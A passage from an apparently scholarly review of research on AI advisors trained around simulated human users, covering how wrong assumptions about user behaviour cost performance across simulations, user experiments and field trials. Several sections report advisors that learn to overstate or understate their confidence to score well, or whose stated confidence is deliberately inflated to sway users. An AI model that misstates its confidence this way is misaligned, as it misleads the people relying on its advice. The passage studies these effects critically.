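| First synthetic set | 85.8% | −16.5 | +0.102 | +0.061 |
| Second synthetic set | 88.5% | −2.0 | +0.079 | −0.006 |
| Deaths in hospital | 88.1% | −0.4 | +0.066 | −0.035 |
| Recidivism | 66.9% | −17.0 | +0.015 | −0.020 |
| FICO credit risk | 72.9% | −24.7 | +0.013 | −0.075 |
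| German credit | 75.4% | −1.5 | 0 | −0.019 |

Expected utility, the average of the training objective ψ, rose most on the first synthetic dataset, from 0.524 to 0.626. But empirical utility, which measures actual payoffs, fell on five of the six datasets. The neural networks did slightly better on the synthetic datasets, but their empirical utility also fell on all four real ones, by 0.021 to 0.074. So on real data, team training lowered actual payoffs even when users behaved as assumed.

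### Why the two measures disagree

Bansal and colleagues first suspected that the training algorithm was getting stuck short of the best classifier. To rule this out, they reduced the real datasets to their two most informative features and searched exhaustively for the best linear classifier. Expected utility now rose on all six datasets, by 0.016 to 0.121, but empirical utility still fell on five. Classifiers with higher empirical utility did exist, since a search that maximized it directly raised it on four of the six test sets, by 0.005 to 0.068. They attribute the small losses on the other two to overfitting. They conclude that the main problem is a mismatch between the objective and the measure of success, which is common in machine learning, but they still defend expected utility as the right standard for decisions under uncertainty.

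The objective's bias toward overstated confidence is one way the mismatch can arise. With the payoffs above, an honest confidence of q on a yes-or-no case has an average score under ψ of

(2q − 1)².

The user's actual average payoff from accepting is 2q − 1, which is larger than the score under ψ. Accepting is worth more than solving once q exceeds 0.75, but the score under ψ exceeds 0.5 only once q exceeds about 0.85. When q is between those values, an honest recommendation helps the user but scores lower than having the user solve the task. Training can remove these recommendations by teaching the advisor to overstate its confidence, or to understate it so much that the user solves the task.

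After team training, the classifier was uncertain about every case in the FICO data. Its expected utility rose from 0.487 to 0.500, the same as when the user solves every case. The recidivism results follow the same pattern. By actual payoffs, the standard advisor was helping, with an empirical utility of 0.575 on FICO and 0.520 on recidivism, and team training removed that benefit. Bansal and colleagues, however, interpret the standard advisor's expected utilities, which were below 0.5, as a sign that it was worse than no advisor.

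### The grid that would test misspecification

Bansal and colleagues also varied the user's accuracy and the penalty for errors. On FICO, the gain in expected utility grew from 0.013 with a perfect user to 0.133 with one who is right 80% of the time. Raising the penalty from 1 to 5 eliminated the gain on the hospital data but increased it from 0 to 0.118 on German credit. These results help a designer judge where team training might be worthwhile. However, the researchers trained a new advisor for each setting and evaluated it with the same values, so the results do not test misspecification.

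To test this properly, a designer would list several models of user behavior, train one advisor for each, and add a standard advisor and perhaps one trained with a robust objective. The results would form a grid with a row for each advisor and a column for each type of user, and each cell would hold that pair's team utility on new cases. The results of Bansal and colleagues all belong in the standard advisor's row or in the matched cells, where the user behaves as the advisor's training assumed. In any other cell, the misspecification regret is the matched advisor's utility in the same column minus the utility in that cell.

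Such a grid takes little computation because each simulated user is a formula. Five behavior models require five training runs, and scoring the 25 advisor-user pairs adds little work. The scores should use actual payoffs instead of ψ, and the designer needs many random splits of the data because scores typically differ by only a few hundredths. Researchers have filled in a similar grid for agents in a cooperation game, but apparently not for advisors.

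The published results omit users who accept every recommendation, but their team utility can be calculated from the advisors' accuracies. With an advisor of accuracy A, they would get an average of 2A − 1 per case, so each percentage point of lost accuracy reduces team utility by 0.02. On FICO, they would get 0.458 with the standard advisor and −0.036 with the team-trained one, a loss of 0.49. The loss would be 0.34 on recidivism, 0.33 on the first synthetic dataset, and at most 0.04 on the other three.

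Team training of the linear classifier improved empirical utility for the assumed users only on the first synthetic set. Utility there rose by 0.061 for those users but fell by 0.33 for users who accept everything, so the standard advisor is better on that set once about 16% of users accept everything. In the earlier example with two invented advisors, the figure was 65%. The figures differ because the two team-trained advisors gave up different amounts of accuracy on the cases they left to the user.

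### Users who trust an advisor that agrees with them

In *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, Amin and colleagues simulate the users described earlier who, when unsure, follow the AI with probability 1 − D, where D is its rate of disagreement with them on cases where they feel sure. Let H be the user's errors on those sure cases. Let U be the user's errors and M the AI's errors on the cases where the user is unsure, with all three counted as shares of all cases. The team's error rate is then

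H + (1 − D)M + DU = H + M + D(U − M).

The more the AI improves on the user's judgment in unsure cases, the larger U − M becomes in the last term, and the more each disagreement elsewhere adds to the team's error rate. If H is 0.02, U is 0.20, M is 0.10 and D is 10%, the team errs on 13% of cases. Retraining that halves M to 0.05 but raises D to 50% increases the error rate to 14.5%, even though the AI is now better in the cases where the user needs it.

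Even an AI that is always right loses some of its users' reliance when it contradicts them on cases where they feel sure. If users are right on 90% of those cases, the AI contradicts them on the other 10%.

Amin and colleagues propose training two models, an aligned model that agrees with the user when the user is sure and a complementary model that is right when the user is unsure. An ideal system would switch between them according to the user's confidence, but a deployed system usually can't observe that. They therefore show the recommendation of whichever model is more confident. They prove that this comes close to ideal switching under certain conditions, including that the models' confidence is roughly calibrated and that the aligned model is always the more confident one when the user is sure.

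They also derive a lower limit on the gain over the best single model,

½κμp(1 − p)d²,

where p is the share of sure cases, d the distance between the two models' parameters, μ a measure of how sharply the losses curve, and κ = 2α − 1, with α the user's accuracy when sure. The gain is therefore largest when the two kinds of case are equally common and call for very different models. In simulated college admissions it varied as predicted, and it shrank gradually as the system more often picked the wrong model. The proof covers a weighted sum of the two models' losses. The team's error rate contains a product of D and M, so the formula is only a guide to it.

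The main experiment used photographs of five everyday objects, which people recognize easily, and five dog breeds, which they confuse. Amin and colleagues built the simulated users from 4,644 human labels on 500 images. The table gives the team accuracies with these users, along with the AI's own accuracy, which is what a user who accepts all its advice would achieve.

| Advisor | Team accuracy with the assumed users | With users who accept everything |
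|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.1% | 69.9% |
| Single team-trained model | 70.9% | 65.0% |
| Two models with switching | 75.1% | 82.6% |

The simulated users scored 65.1% without an advisor. The two-model system scored 6.0 percentage points higher than the standard advisor and 4.2 points higher than the single team-trained model. Amin and colleagues report these gains as up to 9% and 6%, which are relative improvements.

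All the test users followed the same reliance rule that the single team-trained model was optimized for. Only how sure a user had to be before ignoring the AI varied, with the threshold drawn between 0.6 and 0.8 for each decision. A supplementary simulation replaced the linear classifiers with decision trees and other kinds of model, which changed the AI but not the users. None of the reported tests included users who follow a different rule.

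The accept-everything column gives partial evidence of how the advisors perform when users do not behave as assumed. The single team-trained model leads the standard advisor by 1.8 points with the assumed users and trails it by 4.9 with users who accept everything. In a mix of these two user types, the standard advisor is better once about 27% accept everything. The two-model system is ahead in both columns, which suggests that it might tolerate misspecification better than a single team-trained model.

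But the combined system's lead may not come from a better fit to user behavior. The researchers stopped training early, when the AI reached roughly human accuracy, so that the user would have something to contribute. The combined system exceeded that accuracy by using two networks, each good at its own half of the task, and was 13 points more accurate than the standard advisor. A fairer comparison would be with an equally accurate standard advisor. At 82.6%, the combined system alone would also have been more accurate than the system and user together.

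### Estimating each person's acceptance pattern

*Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* and its successor by Wolczynski and colleagues estimate each expert's reliance rule from past responses. In both papers, the expert decides first and then sees the AI's advice. Advice can change the decision only if it contradicts the expert, and resolving a contradiction takes effort whether or not the expert accepts the advice.

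Let k be the effort of resolving one contradiction, as a fraction of the cost of a wrong decision. When the AI and the expert disagree on a yes-or-no case, exactly one of them is right. If the AI is right with probability t, switching to its answer avoids t − (1 − t) = 2t − 1 errors on average. With an acceptance probability of p and equally costly errors, advice is worth giving only if

p(2t − 1) > k.

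Otherwise the advisor should withhold it. If t is 0.8 and k is 0.3, an expert who accepts 60% of the time gains 0.36 − 0.3 = 0.06 on average from each contradiction, while one who accepts 40% of the time loses 0.06. A designer who mistakes the second expert for the first will build an advisor whose contradictions do net harm. In the accept-or-solve model, a constant acceptance probability made no difference to the choice of advisor, because users who ignored advice were no worse off for having received it, whereas here they are.

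*Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* first tests its advisor with perfect knowledge of each expert's acceptance pattern. The simulated experts are faultless on some cases and guess on others. Rational experts accept advice only where they guess, and irrational ones only where they are already faultless. Neutral experts are in between. On the FICO data, with no effort penalty for contradicting the expert, the error rates were as follows.

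| Simulated expert | Expert alone | With a standard advisor | With an advisor fitted to the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 22.9% | 10.0% | 11.1% |
| Neutral | 22.9% | 24.1% | 21.1% |
| Irrational | 22.0% | 41.2% | 22.0% |

The column for the standard advisor, which ignores how people accept advice, shows its results with three kinds of user, as in one row of the grid. With rational experts, the standard advisor did slightly better than the fitted advisor. Rational experts need no protection from bad advice, and the fitted advisor had to learn from limited data when to advise and sometimes got this wrong. With irrational experts, the standard advisor nearly doubled the error rate, while the fitted advisor gave no advice.

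The paper then estimates the acceptance pattern from fewer and fewer observations, with k at 0.3. The fitted advisor lost some of its benefit. Even when the acceptance model was only 60% to 85% accurate, depending on the setting, the advisor generally still did better than a rival method that accounted for the expert's past decisions but not for acceptance or effort. The more an advisor gained from a perfect acceptance model, the less accurate the model could be before the advantage disappeared.

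The successor study uses a more realistic acceptance rule, taken from earlier experiments with people, in which experts are more likely to accept the AI's advice when its confidence is high compared with their own. Wolczynski and colleagues also trained an advisor on the assumption that experts accept everything, then paired it with experts who follow the more realistic rule, which comes close to an off-diagonal cell of the grid. Across three datasets and a range of effort costs, this advisor sometimes left the team worse off than the expert alone, but the advisor that used an estimated acceptance pattern did not.

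One example shows how an advisor can lose value by wrongly assuming that users will accept all its advice. A simulated heart specialist diagnoses men with 90% accuracy and women with 60%, but is 97.5% confident about both. The advisor that made this assumption gave highly accurate advice about women, but the specialist often rejected it because the advisor did not state it confidently enough. The advisor fitted to the specialist used more confident rules and directed 65% of its advice to women, although most of the patients were men. It added more value than the first advisor and interrupted the specialist less often.

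Wolczynski and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to the acceptance model to test the effect of poor estimates. The benefit shrank as the estimates moved away from the expert's true behavior, but the advisor still largely avoided doing worse than the expert alone. Testing the advisor with the expert on a separate set of cases, and not deploying it if it added nothing, slightly reduced the remaining losses.

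These results are more reassuring about harm than about misspecification regret. An advisor that withholds all its advice can't make the expert perform worse, but its regret equals the full benefit a correctly fitted advisor would have brought. Both studies also degraded the estimates with sparse data or added noise, which push some estimates up and others down. In practice, the errors could all go in the same direction, for example if a hospital records how doctors respond in quiet weeks and deploys the advisor in busy ones.

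Wrong assumptions about payoffs are a separate danger. In another example, missing a case of heart disease is treated as three times as bad as a false alarm. When the fitted advisor contradicted the expert, its average stated confidence was 0.87, but it was right only 35% of the time. Its confidence is the precision of a rule over all the cases the rule covers, and the rule is likely to fail in the cases where a good expert disagrees. The advice still added value because it caught misses, but the expert made 17.6% more errors in total. If false alarms were really as bad as misses, the same advice would have been harmful.

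### A false assumption that speeds up learning

A wrong assumption can still be useful if the alternative is to learn everything from scratch. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) studies a person who repeatedly sees an AI's confidence, combines it with their own, makes a yes-or-no decision and then learns the true answer. The learner is the decision-maker, not the advisor. Regret here means the utility lost over all T decisions compared with the best possible rule.

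Without any assumptions, the person has to learn what to do for every combination of their own confidence and the AI's. With 5 levels for the person and 100 for the AI, there are 500 combinations. Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that for any way of learning, there is a situation in which regret grows at least in proportion to √(500T).

The task is easier under perfect alignment, meaning that the chance of a "yes" never falls when both confidences rise. The best rule then sets one threshold on the AI's confidence for each level of the person's confidence, so there are 5 thresholds to learn instead of 500 separate decisions. Regret grows at most in proportion to √(5T log T), no matter how finely the AI reports its confidence.

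Perfect alignment rarely holds, so Corvelo Benz and colleagues ran their learning method on data from two studies in which people solved simple tasks with AI assistance. A learner that wrongly assumed perfect alignment could still have lower regret than one that made no such assumption, provided that a weaker form of alignment held. The false assumption excluded many rules that were unlikely to be good, which reduced regret more than the error increased it.

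Over a long enough period, the false assumption can do more harm than good. If it leads to a rule that is worse than the best one by 0.01 per decision, the loss is 10 after 1,000 decisions and 100 after 10,000. Regret that grows with √T only about triples over those additional decisions. By analogy, this suggests that a simple behavior model for a team-trained advisor is most defensible when data on users are scarce, and that the designer should relax it as records accumulate. It is only an analogy because the assumption in this study concerns how confidence relates to the truth, not how people respond to advice.

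### What simulated users leave out

The designer of a simulation decides how its users behave. Wolczynski and colleagues took the form of their acceptance rule from research on people but set its parameters themselves, including how strongly experts respond to a difference in expected benefit. They acknowledge that real experts may be more complex. Testing advisors against many rules for user behaviour would make the results depend less on the designer's choice of any one rule, but the tests would still only include rules that somebody had thought of.

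Simulated mistakes may also be more random than real ones. In the photograph experiment, Amin and colleagues generated each person's answers from records of how often people confuse one category with another. If a simulated person misidentifies a fifth of the terriers, which ones they get wrong is largely random. Real people tend to fail on blurred or unusual photographs, which may be difficult for the AI as well. An AI can help less when it makes the same mistakes as the person, so such simulations probably overstate how much any advisor can help.

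These models represent effort only as a number, so simulated users don't get tired, skim the last cases of the evening, or discover that checking a recommendation takes longer than expected. Most simulated users also follow the same rule throughout. Bansal and colleagues note that real users' understanding of an AI can change with experience and differ from person to person, and they leave open whether their simple user model is good enough to produce gains in practice.

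A simulation can't establish how common each type of user is. On the synthetic data, the standard advisor starts to outperform the team-trained one when 16% of users accept all advice. On the photographs, the threshold is 27%. Whether a particular hospital or bank is above those levels depends on how its own staff respond to advice.

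## Experiments and field trials with real decision-makers

An experiment with people can measure how much a wrong model of user behavior hurts performance only if it compares advisors built for different behavior models. Most experiments compare one new advisor with a standard one. They can show that a design helped its users, but not how much worse the results would have been under a different assumption about those users. The closest to a direct measurement is an online hiring game in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* by McLaughlin and Spiess (2024).

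### A hiring game with four advisors

Participants in the game decided whether to hire each of 25 invented applicants, who were either good or bad for the job. They earned a $2 bonus if their decision on one applicant, picked at random, was right. They saw each applicant's role but not their personality type, a letter from A to E. The advisor had access to the type but not the role. Participants could also see a chart of the whole pool, which had five applicants of each type.

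| Role | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering (2 of each type) | good | good | good | good | good |
| Sales (2 of each type) | bad | good | good | good | bad |
| Communications (1 of each type) | bad | bad | bad | good | good |

Someone who knows only the role can get 76% of the decisions right by hiring everyone except the Communications applicants, and someone who knows only the type can get the same percentage right by hiring everyone except type A.

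McLaughlin and Spiess built four advisors. Each is the best possible one for a user who behaves in a particular way.

| Advisor | A | B and C | D | E | Best for users who |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive | reject | hire | hire | hire | follow all advice and guess without it |
| Triage | reject | no advice | hire | hire | follow all advice and use the role well without it |
| Complementary | reject | hire | hire | reject | ignore advice on engineers and guess without it |
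| Complementary Triage | reject | no advice | hire | reject | ignore advice on engineers and use the role well without it |

The Predictive advisor is the standard advisor, since no other rule is more accurate by itself. It recommends hiring type E because three of those five applicants are good. But two of the three good applicants are engineers, whom a sensible participant would hire anyway. The advice matters only for the other three applicants, and two of them are bad, so the Complementary advisor recommends rejecting type E. This lowers its own accuracy from 76% to 72%.

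Because the pool is so small, the share of right decisions can be found by counting for every pairing of an advisor with an assumed user. The first four rows below assume that users who ignore advice on engineers hire all of them. The last row shows the results with people.

| Users | Predictive | Triage | Complementary | Complementary Triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow all advice, guess without it | 76% | 64% | 72% | 60% |
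| Follow all advice, use the role without it | 76% | 84% | 72% | 80% |
| Ignore advice on engineers, guess without it | 84% | 80% | 88% | 84% |
| Ignore advice on engineers, use the role without it | 84% | 92% | 88% | 96% |
| Participants | 76.2% | 78.8% | 81.6% | 80.1% |

In theory, a wrong assumption about the user lowers accuracy by 4 to 16 percentage points, but the differences were smaller with people. 1,083 participants finished the game, about 240 with each advisor and about 120 with none. Those without an advisor got 69.5% of decisions right. The Complementary advisor raised this by 12.1 points and the Predictive advisor by 6.7. A designer who assumed that people follow all advice would have chosen the Predictive advisor and lost 5.4 points, or 45% of the Complementary advisor's gain.

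Based on the standard errors, the 95% confidence interval for that loss is 3.7 to 7.1 points. The loss estimates misspecification regret relative to the best of the four advisors tested. An untested advisor might have done better, which would make the true regret larger. But picking the highest of four noisy averages tends to overstate the best advisor's performance slightly, and therefore the regret.

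Complementary Triage, the best advisor for a fully rational user, came second, 1.5 points behind the Complementary advisor. That gap is well within chance, but participants clearly did not gain the 4 points that a fully rational user would have gained from Complementary Triage. Such a user would have got 96% right with it and 92% with the Complementary advisor, whose recommendations to hire Communications applicants they would have ignored. Complementary Triage leaves types B and C to the user, and people working without advice fell short of the 76% they could have reached by looking only at the role. They hired from each role roughly in proportion to how many of its applicants were good, instead of always hiring from Sales and never from Communications. McLaughlin and Spiess also suspect that a more complicated advisor is harder to use.

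Participants did, however, override advice with some skill. Each decision was yes or no, so an override either corrected a wrong recommendation or replaced a right one with a mistake. Participants with the Complementary advisor overrode 25.6% of its recommendations and were 9.6 percentage points more accurate than the advisor. About 17.6% of their decisions must have been corrections and 8% new mistakes. Participants with the Predictive advisor overrode 19.7% of its recommendations, and the numbers of corrections and new mistakes were almost equal.

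### Could a robust objective have picked the winner?

Treating the four assumed users as a small ambiguity set shows which advisor each objective would have chosen before the experiment. No objective singles out the advisor that did best with people. Every advisor averages exactly 80% over the four users, so average performance doesn't separate them. Minimax regret rules out only Complementary Triage, whose largest regret is 16 points, and leaves the other three tied at 12. Maximin selects the Predictive advisor, whose worst result is 76%, but that advisor came last with people.

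The maximin choice also depends on whether the users in the third row guess about engineers too. If they do, all four figures in that row fall by 20 points, and maximin selects the Complementary advisor instead. Regrets don't change, because the drop is the same for every advisor. McLaughlin and Spiess find a similar limit in a minimax rule they derive from unassisted decisions. The rule can select either the Predictive or the Complementary advisor, depending on how strongly compliance is assumed to correlate with mistakes. In this game, only evidence about how people respond to advice could settle the choice.

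### Who understood the advisor

The experiment made the advisor unusually easy to understand. Each screen showed which types the advisor recommended hiring, along with the chart of the pool. About 35% of the people who started the survey failed the questions about the pool and never played. Still, 376 of the 961 participants with an advisor got at least one question about the advisor wrong.

These 376 participants did as well as the others with the Predictive advisor but gained nothing further from the other three advisors. Only the 585 who understood their advisor benefited from a better-chosen one. The comparison is imperfect because people answered these questions after learning which advisor they had, and some advisors are harder to understand than others. The results for the smaller group are also noisy. Still, the findings suggest that a designer who models users correctly in theory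 may see little of the predicted gain in a workplace where few people know how the tool works.

The game differs from work in other ways. It took around twelve minutes, participants never learned whether they had been right, and the score did not account for effort. McLaughlin and Spiess also knew exactly how the role, the type and the right answer were related, a relationship that an employer would have to estimate.

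### Advice fitted to observed behavior

McLaughlin and Spiess built their behavior models by reasoning. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) had earlier fitted a behavior model to data and then tested the resulting advice on people. They used four tasks with two possible answers per question: naming a painting's period, recognizing a US city in a photograph, spotting sarcasm in an online comment, and guessing a person's income level from census data.

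Each of 246 participants answered 32 questions from one task. They marked their answer and confidence on a slider, saw the advice on the same slider, and could then move their mark, which they did about half the time. The advice was the average answer of earlier participants, used in place of an AI's, and was roughly calibrated.

The behavior model had two parts, each a small neural network. One predicted whether a person would change their answer at all, and the other predicted by how much. Both used the person's confidence, the advice, and background such as age, education and opinion of AI. Vodrahalli and colleagues then searched for a way of restating the advisor's confidence that would give this modeled user the best final answers. If A is the logarithm of the odds that the recommended answer is right, the restated confidence is

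1 / (1 + e^−(αA + β)),

where α and β are the two numbers to be found. The recommendation itself never changes. With α = 1 and β = 1, for example, a confidence of 0.6 becomes 0.80, and no recommendation has a stated confidence below 0.73. The fitted version did overstate confidence, with a high minimum.

The researchers recruited 50 new people per task and showed each person either the original or the restated confidence. Restating the confidence improved final accuracy on nearly all tasks. They then tested the same formula, which had been fitted to Americans, in the United Kingdom, with 50 participants on each of two tasks. Accuracy there rose by 8.5 points on the paintings task and 1.7 points on the cities task. Across both countries, the improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.009).

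This is evidence that a fitted behavior model can work for new people. It doesn't show whether a model works on a new task, because Vodrahalli and colleagues fitted one model to all four tasks and tested it on the same four.

A further experiment raises doubts about how much the behavior model contributed. Vodrahalli and colleagues gave about 100 people paintings to classify with one of four versions of the advice. After an adjustment for people's first answers, the original advice improved accuracy by 19.0 points and the fitted version by 28.5. A version that showed the same high confidence for every recommendation improved it by 29.1. These figures are imprecise, with about 25 people per version, but they provide no evidence that the details of the fitted model mattered. Much of the fitted version's advantage over the original advice may have come from showing higher confidence.

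Making the AI sound more confident helps when its advice is better than the user's own judgment, as it was here. On the painting task, the advice was right 90% of the time, while people working alone were right 64% of the time. If users know more than the designer assumes, the same change would push them toward worse answers. Participants also received no feedback, so they could not learn to discount the inflated confidence. Vodrahalli and colleagues don't recommend the method for practical use, and they call for behavior models that account for their own errors.

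### Training on the cases where people are unsure

Mahmood, Lu and Yin, in *Designing Behavior-Aware AI to Improve the Human-AI Team Performance*, changed the AI's recommendations instead of its stated confidence. Their behavior model is the threshold rule that Amin and colleagues later built on: users keep their own answer if their confidence in it exceeds a threshold, and otherwise take the AI's. An error by the AI matters only where the user would accept it. The best training weight for a case is therefore the probability of acceptance,

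w = 1 − F(C),

where C is the user's confidence on that case and F(C) is the share of thresholds below C. If thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, this is just 1 − C. A case on which people are 40% confident then counts six times as much as one on which they are 90% confident.

Before involving people, Mahmood and colleagues simulated 100,000 college applicants to test what happens when an advisor is trained on the wrong thresholds. They trained an advisor for each of several threshold distributions and paired it with users who followed the others, which covers some of the pairings needed to test misspecification. The advisor trained for the true distribution was always best. In most cases, an advisor trained for a wrong one still beat the standard advisor. The exception was a population with thresholds near the two extremes, where most people accept advice either almost always or almost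 never. That fits the earlier calculations, in which the standard advisor did better with users who accept everything. Because all the simulated users followed some threshold, the simulation tests only wrong threshold values and doesn't cover users who decide in some other way.

Mahmood and colleagues ran their experiment with people on the photographs of objects and dogs that Amin and colleagues later used in their simulation. In a pilot, 206 people labeled 500 of the images, and the researchers used agreement on each image as a measure of confidence. They then trained a standard advisor and a behavior-aware one, stopping the training of both when their accuracy was close to that of humans. Each of 130 participants classified 18 images with help from one of the two advisors.

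| Images | Standard AI alone | Behavior-aware AI alone | People with standard AI | People with behavior-aware AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 86% | 63% | 82% | 86% |
| Dogs | 61% | 71% | 55% | 64% |
| All | 73% | 67% | 68% | 75% |

The behavior-aware AI was 67% accurate and the standard AI 73%, yet people using the behavior-aware AI were 7 points more accurate than people using the standard one. People using the standard AI would have done better by accepting all of its advice. If some users accepted all advice and the rest behaved like these participants, the standard AI would produce higher average accuracy once the first group made up more than about 54% of users. In the simulation by Amin and colleagues, the corresponding share was 27%.

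The participants didn't behave quite as the model assumed, and this helped. On the half of the images where the pilot data predicted high confidence, the behavior-aware AI was right 64% of the time by itself and 85% of the time when paired with people. People alone were right 72% of the time in the pilot, though on other images. Under the assumed rule, whether users accept advice depends only on their confidence in their own answer, but these people seem to have judged the advice as well. Bad advice is easy to dismiss when it labels a church as a terrier, but it would be harder to spot on hard images or medical scans, so the result may owe something to the choice of task.

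Mahmood and colleagues tested only one behavior model on people, so their experiment measured the loss from using the standard advisor, about 7 points, but not the loss from training an advisor for the wrong kind of user.

### Limiting the user's choices

Another way to deal with uncertainty about whether users will accept advice is to limit the options they can choose from. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that removes the options an AI rates poorly and lets the person choose among the rest. The researchers tested it on 1,600 people, who each played ten rounds of a game about fighting a forest fire. At every step, the player picks one burning tile on a 10-by-10 map to extinguish, and fire may spread from the others.

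The AI scores each burning tile from 0 to 1. The system offers every tile whose score is within ε of the best one, with a small random allowance. The player may choose any burning tile at ε = 1, but only the highest-scoring one when ε is near 0. Straitouri and colleagues observed play at many values of ε and looked for the value with the best results. The system makes no recommendation, so they did not need to predict when people would follow one.

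At the best setting, with ε around 0.1, players scored 29.65% better than people with a free choice and 2.31% better than the AI alone. The gain over the AI alone is small but statistically significant. Since the two extremes of ε reproduce the person alone and the AI alone, a well-tuned system can't do worse than either on average.

The design still depends on users, but through a single number, ε. If the players who set ε were beginners and the eventual users are experts, the system will be too restrictive, and the experts can't override it. Straitouri and colleagues prove that performance changes at most in proportion to an error in ε. This offers no protection in practice, because with the game's settings the factor of proportionality is about 1.6 million times the largest reward from a single step, far more than any loss an error in ε could actually cause. The experiment gives better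 evidence that ε doesn't have to be exact, since several values beat both the person and the AI.

Tuning by trial also takes thousands of rounds, which are easy to run in a game but not in an intensive care unit. Where the law or professional ethics gives a person the final say, a system that forbids most options may defeat the purpose of having them decide.

### Choosing when to show advice

Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, leave all options open but withhold advice on some cases. For a case x, let r₀(x) be the probability that people err without advice and r₁(x) the probability that they err with it. The value of showing the advice is

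V(x) = r₀(x) − r₁(x).

The best policy shows advice where V(x) is positive, starting with the largest values if it can show advice only so often. This requires past decisions on similar cases, both with and without advice, but no account of why or how often people accept advice.

Two user studies from September 2026 compared letting the learned policy decide when to give advice with letting people ask for it. Each of the 545 participants classified 20 noisy images or 20 possibly fraudulent emails, with advice available on at most 6 or 14 of them. For images, the advice was a short list of likely categories. The learned policy raised accuracy on images to 80%, compared with 77% when people asked for advice. It made no difference on emails, where accuracy was 82% with the policy and 83% when people asked.

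One reason may be that people treated advice differently when they hadn't asked for it. On the same set of emails, participants followed 96% of the advice they requested but only 85% of the advice they hadn't requested. On images, the figures were 93% and 91%. If participants had always followed the email advice that the policy showed them, their accuracy would have been 85%. The difference in how often they followed advice doesn't prove that people resent unrequested advice, because people who ask are likely to feel unsure and would probably follow advice more often anyway. But it shows how even a design without an acceptance model can be misspecified, since the estimate of r₁ comes from people who received advice in one way and may not hold for people who receive it in another.

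Giacchetta and colleagues bound the damage from such errors. Suppose the estimates of V have a root-mean-square error of 0.1, and the policy shows advice in the 30% of cases where it estimates a benefit. The team can then do at most 5.5 points (√0.3 × 0.1) worse than with no advice, and at most 7.7 points (√0.6 × 0.1) worse than with a perfect policy that also shows advice in 30% of cases. Both limits are larger than the policy's 3-point gain on images, so a designer would need considerably better estimates for the guarantee to be useful.

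### Warehouses and merchants

Evidence from workplaces is scarcer. The best field test of adapting advice to its users is *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (Sun, Zhang, Hu and Van Mieghem, 2022). In Alibaba's warehouses, software tells workers which box to use for an order, and workers sometimes take a larger one. Sun and colleagues predicted which instructions workers were likely to override and changed them in advance, which cut deviations by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5% on the packages concerned.

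The original software was in effect designed for workers who follow every instruction, so the 4.5% can be read as part of the time lost in real work by assuming full adherence. It covers only the packages where that assumption was most doubtful, so the percentage lost over all packages must be smaller. Team utility would also have to include the cost of the boxes. If the new instructions call for larger ones, extra spending on cardboard and shipping space offsets some of the benefit of the saved time.

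The drop in deviations is weaker evidence that the advice helped than the drop in packing time. A designer can always reduce overrides by recommending what people would have done anyway, even though such advice adds nothing. Likewise, participants in the hiring game made better decisions with the Complementary advisor than with the Predictive one, even though they overrode it more often.

In a 2020 field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha, merchants overrode 71.24% of a tool's recommendations. This is strong evidence against designing for full adherence, but it doesn't measure misspecification regret. If the merchants had ignored advice at random, on decisions that didn't affect one another, the best advice would have been the same as for people who followed all of it. If they mostly overrode bad recommendations, a different tool might have gained little. If they fell back on poor habits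 at critical moments, as in Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's machine and patient models, the best advice could have been quite different. To tell these cases apart, a company would have to record what its merchants did instead and how it turned out, and try a second advisor on a random share of the decisions.

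## Agents and assistants trained with simulated partners

Researchers have compared AIs built for different kinds of user more often in cooperative games and conversation than in advice. Game-playing agents and conversational assistants often train with a simulated person before they work with real people, and several studies changed only the simulated person to see how much it matters.

The size of the losses doesn't carry over directly to advice, because an advisor's user can still solve the case alone. In a game that needs two players, a person whose partner misjudges them may be unable to finish the task.

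### A kitchen with two cooks

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) studied a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it for 20 points. They share the points and can easily block each other.

Developers often train game-playing AI through self-play, in which an agent practices with copies of itself. This works well in competitive games even though people play differently from the copies, because an opponent's mistakes only help the agent. In a cooperative game, a partner's mistakes hurt both players. In one of the paper's examples, an agent expects its partner to coordinate on an option worth 8 points but gets only 1 when the partner chooses badly.

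Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchen layouts. They trained one imitation model on half of the recordings to serve as a practice partner, and another on the other half to stand in for the real human in tests. An agent trained with the practice partner did much better with the stand-in than self-play agents did, but worse than an agent trained with the stand-in itself. The difference between those last two agents is the misspecification regret from training with the wrong model.

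A planning algorithm that calculated its moves from an exact human model was more fragile. It did well when it had the stand-in's own model but got stuck in loops when it had the other imitation model. The researchers had made the modeled humans fully predictable to keep the calculation manageable, so the planner did not account for unexpected behavior.

Sixty people then each played all five layouts with one of three agents. The agent trained with the imitation model scored significantly higher than the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and than one from a group of agents that had practiced with one another (p < 0.01). It scored highest in three layouts and about the same as the better of the other two agents in the rest. Carroll and colleagues suspect that the imitation model was a poor match for people in some layouts.

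The lead was smaller with real people than in simulation, probably because people adapt. The self-play agent kept taking one route to the delivery counter even when someone stood in the way, and people learned to move. The imitation model could not learn to do this. A simulation with fixed users can therefore overstate how much a wrong model of user behavior hurts performance, since real users may make up for part of the designer's error.

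### Practice with a varied population

Carroll and colleagues proposed training with many human models at once. The models would not each have to be accurate, as long as together they covered the range of human behavior. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tried a version of this that needs no data from people.

The researchers first trained 32 agents separately through self-play, each from different random settings so that they could develop different habits, such as which side to pass on. They saved a copy of each agent before training, when it reached half its final score, and at the end, which gave 96 partners of varying skill. They then froze these partners and trained a new agent with partners drawn at random from the pool. Because every partner was equally likely to be drawn, this amounts to training for the average objective.

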